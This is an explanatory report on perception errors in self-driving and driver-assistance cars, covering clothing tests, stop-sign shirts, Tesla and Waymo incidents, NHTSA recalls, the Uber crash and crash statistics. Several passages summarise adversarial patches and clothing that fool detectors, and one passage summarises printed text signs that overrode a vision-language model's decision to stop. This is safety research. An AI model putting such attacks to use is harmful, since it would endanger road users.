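The motoring organisation AAA later ran a similar test with proper work clothing, consisting of a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, each driven at 40 km/h five times per condition. By day, the work clothing never led to more collisions. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, its effect varied by car.

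| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided, work clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The totals for the four cars are similar, at 12 of 20 and 13 of 20, but the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with work clothing. With so few runs, this could be luck. If clothing had no effect, the Accord's two avoided collisions in ten runs would both fall among the five runs with ordinary clothing 22% of the time. The CR-V's failure to respond to reflective clothing makes a real effect more plausible, although the CR-V is a different model.

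All these errors are failures to detect a person, whereas the green hat error would be detecting a signal that is not there. Emergency braking systems also handle only a small part of driving, and do not control whether a car sets off at a junction. Their makers have to avoid needless braking, so the systems may not brake for weak evidence of a person that a robotaxi would act on. A robotaxi with lidar could also measure the dummy's shape.

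The check for people in the planned path works only if the car detects them. In these tests, whether some production cars detected a person depended on what the person was wearing.

### Stop signs on a shirt and a billboard

Printed stop signs are closer to the hat, because the car responds to something that isn't a real signal. Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it near passing Waymo robotaxis. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the case to May 2024. According to Carscoops, Carr first stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the robotaxi might have stopped for a person entering the road. He then tried four more times from the pavement. Mulach, in *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, counted three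 stops in those four attempts and reported that a stopped car drove on when Carr hid the shirt or walked away. At night the cars stopped less consistently.

Comparing the car's behaviour with the shirt visible and hidden is a rough controlled test, since the person and the street stay the same. But the videos all come from one person, and viewers can't know what he left out. The reports mention no comparison with a plain red shirt, so they don't show whether the car responded to the sign or only to its colour. Carr thought the car might have mistaken him for a construction worker holding up a stop sign. If so, it followed a sensible rule but misidentified him. Waymo did not immediately comment.

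A Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found a similar error by accident in April 2021. His Model 3, using the driver-assistance system Autopilot, kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes his video of the car slowing from 35 mph to a standstill beside a billboard showing a stop sign. The billboard was an ordinary reminder to stop for school buses, as Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* explains. The error recurred on several drives, so it was probably not a random glitch, but the evidence comes from one car at one place.

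Researchers had already produced this error on purpose. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, put a television screen on a campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard. It played a restaurant advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports the same response to a sign that appeared for an eighth of a second. Unlike the two sets of videos, these were staged tests under known conditions. They show that the error is possible but don't measure how often ordinary billboards cause it.

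The car's depth sensors could have contradicted the camera, since a picture on a screen is flat. Nassi and colleagues believe the car stopped anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which one sensor's evidence of a hazard is enough to stop the car. Such a policy makes false stops more likely, but it should make false starts at a red light less likely, because the cautious response to seeing both a red lamp and a supposed green one is to wait. The shirt and billboards therefore show that cars can mistake a picture for a signal, but they are weak evidence that a picture would make a waiting car set off.

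A stop sign on a shirt has the same shape, colours and lettering as a real one, while a green hat shares only a colour, and perhaps a rough size, with the lit lamp of a traffic light. Nassi and colleagues built a check that uses more than appearance, combining four small networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of fake objects with no false alarms. A similar check might reject a hat because a hat has no signal housing.

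### Patterns optimised to deceive

Some researchers use adversarial patterns, which a computer adjusts until they change a network's output. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, tested printed patches of this kind near real traffic lights. They mainly tried to make software classify a red light as green, the same outcome as in the hat example. They had full access to the networks they attacked.

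The patches often worked against a single detector in edited images, but less predictably once printed. One version produced a false green light in edited images, but in the real test it only hid the red light. Some patches also caused the detector to find lights that did not exist, though less often when they contained less green. This is the closest result to a green hat in any of these studies, but the green was part of a pattern optimised to fool the detector.

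The team then drove an automated research car through a closed test area. Its software combined detections from several cameras over time and compared them with a map of the traffic lights. The patches sometimes made this system treat a red light as green, and the car kept its speed. The effect was inconsistent and depended on the weather. When the car was close to the light, the software correctly recognised it as red, but in some runs this happened so late that the car stopped beyond the line. The paper does not give a success rate for these drives.

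The safeguards did much of what their designers intended. The system filtered out lights that did not exist and treated a light that disappeared as unknown. When several lights applied to the car, an unaffected light outweighed the one with the patch. The system would probably also have ignored a hat mistaken for a traffic light, but an end-to-end model without a map of traffic lights might have no such filter.

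Other teams have put adversarial patterns on clothes, usually to hide the wearer from a person detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of clothes succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended detector in physical tests, and more than 64% of the time against each of nine detectors with added defences. These tests measured the detectors' output and involved no driving.

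Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed adversarial clothing meant to look like natural camouflage. A computer repeatedly adjusted the pattern's shapes and their arrangement to lower a detector's confidence that a person was present. In digital tests across several detectors, the clothing succeeded 86% of the time on average. This result applies to that pattern, not to camouflage in general.

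A high success rate with an optimised pattern doesn't show how often a detector makes errors with normal clothes. Suppose a computer searches a million patterns and finds the only one that fools the detector, which it does every time. Tests of that pattern would show a 100% success rate, but a pattern picked at random from the million would have a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the detector. Conversely, a detector hardened against adversarial patterns might still fail on both the reflective strips and the school-bus billboard, which nobody optimised to fool it.

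### From a wrong detection to a wrong action

A wrong detection may not change what the car does. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) studied this in the CARLA simulator with shirts that carried a disguised stop-sign pattern. One pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, even though the pattern made the detector more likely to report stop signs. Two pedestrians moving together stopped it in up to half of the runs. A shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, and the single pattern worked only when the team made the pedestrian unrealistically large. Size would be less of an obstacle for a hat imitating a traffic light, since a hat is about as wide as a traffic-light lamp.

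Production cars can also store what they detect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used published methods to try to hide stop and speed-limit signs from four recent car models made by leading brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The other two hid stop signs from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested research models.

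Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, even if it was visible for only one second and then hidden for a minute. This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign and a trick works half the time on each. The trick must work all five times to hide a real sign, which happens in 3% of approaches, but only once to fake one, which happens in 97%.

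That difference may explain why *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a much higher figure. Altered signs made two production systems display a false speed limit or a false warning about children in 97% of runs, whereas the earlier study tested hiding signs. In both studies, the researchers scored the sign shown on the car's display, not how the car drove.

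Software needs a different kind of memory for traffic lights, because their colour changes while the car waits. Software that kept treating a light as green after detecting green in a single frame would be dangerous even if it never mistook a hat for a light. Companies have not made public how long their software must detect green before it lets a waiting car go.

One physical test did produce an unsafe "go". In *CHAI* (2025), a small robotic vehicle followed commands from a general vision-language model, which normally stopped it when another vehicle was directly ahead. Printed signs with written instructions could override the decision to stop. The robot is far simpler than a road car and the signs used words, so the result is more relevant to the risks of models that read text in a scene than to those of coloured clothing.

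### Real light, but few runs

Physical tests include effects that are hard to reproduce by editing an image. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, so its brightness in the camera depends on the lamps, the distance and the angle. A whole car also has exposure control, sensor fusion and memory. Wang and colleagues discovered the sign memory only because they tested whole cars.

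Each run takes time and space, however, so the samples are small. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, in sunshine at 5 mph. If a trick fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After five failures out of five, the limit is 45%, so a green hat that caused no error in five runs could still cause an error in one run out of three.

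The range of objects tested is just as narrow. Kidd and Spivey tested four outfits, AAA tested two, and none of these studies put an ordinary green garment beside a red light. Such a test would also need to vary the garment's shade, its height and the position of the sun.

These results also go out of date quickly. In 2019, AAA ran its night test on earlier versions of the same four models, and they hit the dummy in all 16 runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. Waymo and Tesla have changed their software many times since the T-shirt and billboard videos, so neither video shows how their current cars would respond. Repeating the tests after each major update would show this, but outsiders would first need to know which software version a car was running.

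## Incidents and official investigations on public roads

Cars on public roads pass objects that no test team would think to put beside a road. Some cars have displayed nonexistent traffic lights on their screens, and regulators have investigated others that entered junctions on red or drove into closed lanes. Most records of these events describe only what the car did. The cause could be a learned model, a map, a hand-written rule or an answer from a remote operator, and identifying it usually requires the car's internal data.

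### Moons, flags and purple street lamps

Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) describes a video from a Tesla owner whose car repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for a traffic light. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists two similar cases. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* concerns flags with "COOP" written vertically on them, and *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* concerns a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights.

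The only report in this group of a car mistaking another light for a green traffic light comes from a Tesla owners' forum. In *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*, RNHurt wrote that their 2020 Model X displayed purple street lamps as green traffic lights. RNHurt explained that many white LED street lamps are blue diodes with a coating, and that the light turns purple when the coating fails.

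| Object | What the display showed | Did the car act? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low yellow moon, 2021 | A yellow light, over and over | Unclear, as the article discusses braking but gives no speeds | Videos from two owners |
| Flags with red letters, 2020 | Red lights | Not recorded | One news report |
| Truck carrying signals, 2021 | An endless trail of traffic lights | No braking recorded, at over 80 mph | A driver's post and one news report |
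| Purple street lamps | Green lights at almost every junction | Not tested | One forum post |

Videos of the display are good evidence of a false detection, but they don't show how often it happens or what the car would have done. The display and the planned path can come from different outputs of the same software, as in the modified version of openpilot. RNHurt had rarely used the driving software at night and didn't know whether the false greens would affect its driving or were only a display fault.

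Business Insider also describes a 2020 video that shows a clearer case of a car acting on a false sign. A Tesla on a 40 mph road began to slow for a Burger King sign that it had misidentified as a stop sign, then continued. Tesla fixed the error in a later update.

The flags are relevant to the hat example because they show that coloured cloth can appear on a car's display as a lit signal. The street lamps produced a false green at a junction, but no record describes cloth doing so. The lamps also show that an object may not need to be green to be classified as green. A classifier limited to signal colours has no label for purple, and green may be the nearest.

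A map of traffic-light positions would make it easy to reject the moon, the flags and the truck, since none of them was where a signal should be. The truck was carrying real traffic lights, so the detector's only mistake was to miss that they controlled nothing. The street lamps would be harder to reject. RNHurt wrote that many local junctions have one at each corner to light the pedestrian crossing, which puts them close to the real signals. Another forum member reported that in a couple of squares in Milan, the car picked up a green light meant for other traffic, a different error that a map could also help with.

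Falsely detecting a red or yellow light usually makes a car brake unnecessarily, which can be dangerous on a fast road, but the driver notices at once. If the car falsely detects a green light, it may continue when it should stop. Business Insider's argument that it is safer for Teslas to recognise too many traffic lights than too few is therefore reasonable for red lights and stop signs but wrong for green lights.

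False greens are also much less likely to be noticed. Suppose a car mistakes a street lamp for a green light on 100 approaches to a junction. On 50 of them the real signal is also green, so the error has no effect. On another 45, the car also detects the real red light and waits. On four of the remaining five, the driver brakes in time. On the last, the car enters the junction on red. The other 99 errors leave no trace except on the display, so the small number of reported false greens is weak evidence that they are rare.

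### Teslas that entered junctions on red

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 18 complaints and one media report about red signals. Some complaints allege that the car didn't stop fully or left before the red light ended, and others allege that it failed to detect the signal and display it correctly.

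The document also lists six reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured someone. In at least some of the incidents, the car appeared to have stopped completely before driving in, as in the green hat example, although nothing in the document suggests that a coloured object caused this.

Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the investigators thought the problem might be repeatable. A random glitch would be unlikely to affect several cars in the same place, but a wrong map entry, a badly placed signal, a green light for another lane or low sun at certain hours could. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to fix the problem at that junction, but the document doesn't describe the action. Correcting a map would be a natural way to fix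 one location, though Tesla could also have retrained its model on images from there.

NHTSA attributes the traffic violations to commands from FSD but does not explain why FSD gave those commands. Its investigators want to know whether drivers had enough warning and time to step in, because the driver is legally responsible for supervising FSD. They could order a remedy for poor warnings without finding out what caused the error, which a scientific study would try to explain.

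The investigators' questions to Tesla would nevertheless help to identify a cause. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, they asked for a timeline of every known crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include the signal state that the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, the car's planned actions, and any pedal presses by the driver. The table shows what such records could indicate, though this interpretation is not NHTSA's.

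| What the timeline shows | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| The software recorded green, and the light was red | Perception, such as a false lamp or a light for another lane |
| The software recorded red, and its planned path crossed the line | Planning, or a cue that affects the path without a detected lamp |
| The camera reading was right, and the map disagreed | The map, or the rule for settling such conflicts |
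| The software planned to wait, and the driver pressed the accelerator | The driver |

A green hat could be the cause in either of the first two rows. To distinguish it from other causes, investigators would also need the camera images and, ideally, a rerun of the software with the hat recoloured. NHTSA asked for videos and other imagery from each incident, so the camera images might be available.

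Electrek still listed PE25012 as an open investigation in March 2026, and there is no known published finding on the cause. By then, NHTSA had moved a separate FSD investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA, that investigation concerns how FSD handles reduced visibility and covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Although it isn't about traffic lights, a misleading cue would matter most in poor visibility, as in the earlier example of the green patch in glare.

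### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls give more detail about how the errors happened, because the company owns all its robotaxis and can examine their data after every event. Waymo wrote *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and NHTSA published it, so the report contains the company's account rather than an independent finding.

On 11 April a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. The company's safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

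Waymo's description of the defect covers two different errors, joined by "and/or". In one, the software gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, even if it has detected that the lane is closed. In the other, it doesn't recognise the construction zone. This wording makes it unclear how many of the cars made each error, and the filing's field for the cause is blank. Even the first error could come from either a learned model or weights that engineers set by hand.

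The Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones, so the absence of cones, which caused PlanT 2.0 to fail in simulation, can't explain their behaviour.

Waymo's remedy addressed several possible causes at once. The company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more often. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June.

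The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A state spokesperson said three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). None of these events caused a collision or an injury.

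In another November incident, a Waymo tried to pass a police "traffic break" and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris. The software had to interpret this weaving as a signal to stay behind. This looks like an unfamiliar combination of familiar elements (patrol cars, flashing lights and freeway lanes), although outsiders can't tell from a video whether the software misread the manoeuvre or recognised it but lacked a suitable response.

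California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its other markets. The ban was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV based the ban on the cars' behaviour and did not need to establish its cause.

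On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The recall documents that Rivers describes cover 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, gives the same figure from NHTSA's listing of the hand-signal recall. Some reports instead give 3,871, which is the figure for the earlier recall that covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

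Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one recall at a time. The closed-lane incidents are evidence against relying on that. The June remedy targeted freeway construction zones, but Waymo's cars entered more of them within months. When Waymo filed the November recall, it was still working on a remedy and had kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

An earlier recall shows that better hazard recognition alone may not be enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo described cars on faster roads that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross and slowed down but did not stop.

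### Cars that stopped and then left too early

The second November recall concerns cars that stop for an officer's hand signal but may not stay stopped, according to the Chinese report of NHTSA's listing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the recall, in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

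These reports establish the order of events but not how the software responded when the officer was hidden. It may have dropped the officer's instruction as soon as it stopped detecting the officer, or kept the instruction for a fixed time and then returned to the ordinary traffic rules. A learned model could also have treated the officer's disappearance from view as a cue that the way was clear.

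A Waymo crash report from Austin in May 2026 describes a somewhat similar incident. According to the narrative reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. It collided with a passenger car, and nobody reported an injury. There is no evidence that this was the crash that led to the recall, and the resemblance doesn't show that the two had the same cause.

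In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo that failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

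The filing also mentions features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles. If one of these features made the car move, the car may have detected the red lights correctly, but a rule about making way may have overridden the rule to stop. This explanation is an inference, but it illustrates how a car could leave on red without misreading the lights.

The first remedy may have fallen short here too. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a "recall query" in November 2026 to check whether Waymo's update had worked, and that most of the recorded violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. Repeated failures after a fix could mean that engineers had corrected the model's response in some scenes without changing the general pattern, but an outside observer would see the same failures if the cause were an incomplete rule.

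In both recalls, the car's decision to wait ended before its reason to stop did. The green hat example differs because the red light stays in view, so the software would not need to store it. But if a lorry hid the light for a few seconds, the software would need to store the red light without also storing the hat as a green light.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some of them blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

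In its account of the outage, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests queued and the cars waited for answers. The company said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars more information about power cuts.

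On this account, the learned models had little to do with the delays. The software could usually identify a dark signal and had a rule for handling it. The delays came from a human check that worked for a few cars but failed when hundreds needed it at once. Waymo hasn't published the data outsiders would need to confirm this, such as how long each car waited and what its software had detected.

The outage also shows that a car that waits whenever it is unsure about a light may be safe at a single junction, but a whole fleet doing so can block streets that fire engines and ambulances need. Developers therefore have a reason to let cars proceed on less certain evidence. This could make a false green more dangerous, depending on which requirements they relax. For example, letting a car cross a junction once it has confirmed that every signal is dark should not make it treat a green hat beside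 a lit red lamp as a green light.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its report in November 2019. The report explains the crash almost step by step, using the car's sensor records, the software's internal classifications and a video of the safety operator, who was supposed to take over if the system failed.

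The sensors worked, and the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Over the next few seconds it changed her classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as a newly detected object each time and did not predict that she was crossing the road.

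The software detected an imminent collision about 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called action suppression, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation suggests that hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, with no delay, would have reduced the speed at that point to just under 20 mph. That might have saved her life, but it would not have prevented the collision. Correct tracking from the first detection would have left ample time to stop.

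The NTSB found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. This looks like a learned shortcut, since being near a crossing is a good but imperfect sign that someone is about to cross. However, the NTSB described it as an omission in the design and did not show that a network had learned the association from its training data. The system did detect the pedestrian, and the discarded positions and the one-second delay were also engineers' choices.

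The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was watching a video on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving software was in control.

The crash is weak evidence about the error rates of today's robotaxis, whose software is far more capable than Uber's 2018 test system. It still shows how much information a proper explanation requires. A similar explanation for the Teslas at Joppa would need a record of what the software detected at each moment, how it classified each light and which part of the system issued the command to go.

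### What incident records leave out

Owners tend to film strange or funny errors, and journalists tend to report on them. A car that mistakes the moon for a traffic light gets national coverage, while one that brakes slightly too late at an ordinary junction doesn't. Complaints to regulators also depend on publicity. NHTSA counted 44 complaints when it opened investigation PE25012, and 62 eight weeks later. The increase may reflect new incidents, or owners reporting old ones after learning from the news that they could.

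NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. If a Tesla runs a red light on an empty road, or its driver brakes in time to prevent it from doing so, the error may therefore never appear in this data. Robotaxis have no driver to step in, so mistaking a red light for green could lead to more recorded crashes in a robotaxi fleet than in supervised cars, even if both made the error equally often.

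The totals also count different things. NHTSA warned that its figures for each type of violation overlap because some complaints allege several, and it asked Tesla to count multiple reports of the same incident separately. Waymo's recall filing on closed lanes describes 13 separate events in April and May, but they happened on only three days, and the cars share the same software. Seven cars that reach the same cones on the same night will probably make the same mistake, so an engineer estimating how often the system fails at such closures has closer to three independent observations than 13.

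The main limitation of incident records is that they rarely show how often the cars faced the same situation without trouble. PE25012 covers 2.9 million Teslas equipped with FSD, but many of their owners may seldom use it. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged, but mileage wouldn't show how many red lights the cars met. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading statistics. The office argued that this had exposed dangerous gaps in the safety data NHTSA collects.

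Without such figures, a clear trend can mislead. For example, Waymo's closed-lane events on freeways should have stopped after mid-November, whether or not its software has improved, because its cars no longer drive on freeways.

No green hat incident has been recorded, but this is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Most such confusions would not cause a crash, and a driver might blame the software in general without noticing a pedestrian's clothes. Even if a hat had contributed to one of the six Tesla crashes, the public record would probably show only that the car entered a junction on red.

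## What miles driven can show about rare failures

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage as well as its crashes, so readers can calculate a crash rate, which most incident reports don't allow. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. That is strong evidence about common kinds of crash, but much weaker evidence about an error as rare as mistaking a green hat for a traffic light.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

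By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares all of these cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes in the same areas. The crash counts and 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

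| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

All these figures exclude freeways. Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate because people fail to report about 32% of these crashes to the police. The intervals don't account for the uncertainty in that correction. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

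Waymo researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also show a reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo.

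The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that much of the analysis came only from Waymo's own researchers, although the data were public. In a later independent study for IIHS, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06.

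These judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as crashes, which raises Waymo's crash count. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. That helps explain the low injury rate, but not the low overall crash rate.

The reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area. Both choices are defensible. The reduction in San Francisco is 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in Waymo's, although the two cover different years.

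In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Philip Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. Critics have the opposite incentive. A 2026 report by Impact NYC found that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding. Professional drivers would be a useful comparison, but Waymo points out that there are no public data on their mileage and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

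None of these results apply to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### The argument from total harm

Even if a bizarre error, such as confusing hats with signals, had caused ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, the fleet would still have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers covering the same distance. An injury is no worse when it results from such an error than when it results from a driver texting. On this view, keeping the cars off the road until engineers have removed every strange error would lead to more injuries than the errors cause.

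Human drivers misread scenes too, and they have weaknesses that software lacks. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites US figures showing that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% fatigue. Teoh says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars have never run off the road into trees. They also do well at intersections, where wrongly seeing a green light would be most dangerous. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same mileage.

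Delay therefore allows injuries that driverless cars could have prevented. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the head of GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

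In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier presents an objection based on drug trials: a company whose cancer drug harms patients can't escape regulation by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this objection and the argument it answers compelling. Koopman objects that an average can hide a shift in risk from one group of people to another, and expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the statistics show.

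The total-harm argument supports letting a safer fleet drive, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. Even someone who counts only injuries should want to find the hat error, because a fault that hurts nobody this year could become common if fashion changes or a prank spreads online.

### The rule of three

If a fleet drives a long way without a particular kind of event, simple arithmetic limits how common that event can be. Let λ be the true rate per mile. The probability of no event in n miles is

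(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an event-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and λ ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a fleet needs 300 million event-free miles to show that a rate is below one per 100 million miles. One event raises the requirement to 474 million miles and two raise it to 630 million, because the rule's multiplier of 3 becomes 4.74 after one event and 6.30 after two.

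Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for US road deaths, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

They calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. A test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. That total is so high partly because the assumed improvement is small. If the true death rate were 80% lower, the fleet would have an 87% chance of proving that it was safer than human drivers after about 580 million miles.

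Waymo's mileage has grown much faster than such calculations once assumed. When the company was giving a little over 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average US driver. In its earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week, enough to cover 300 million miles in about 17 months.

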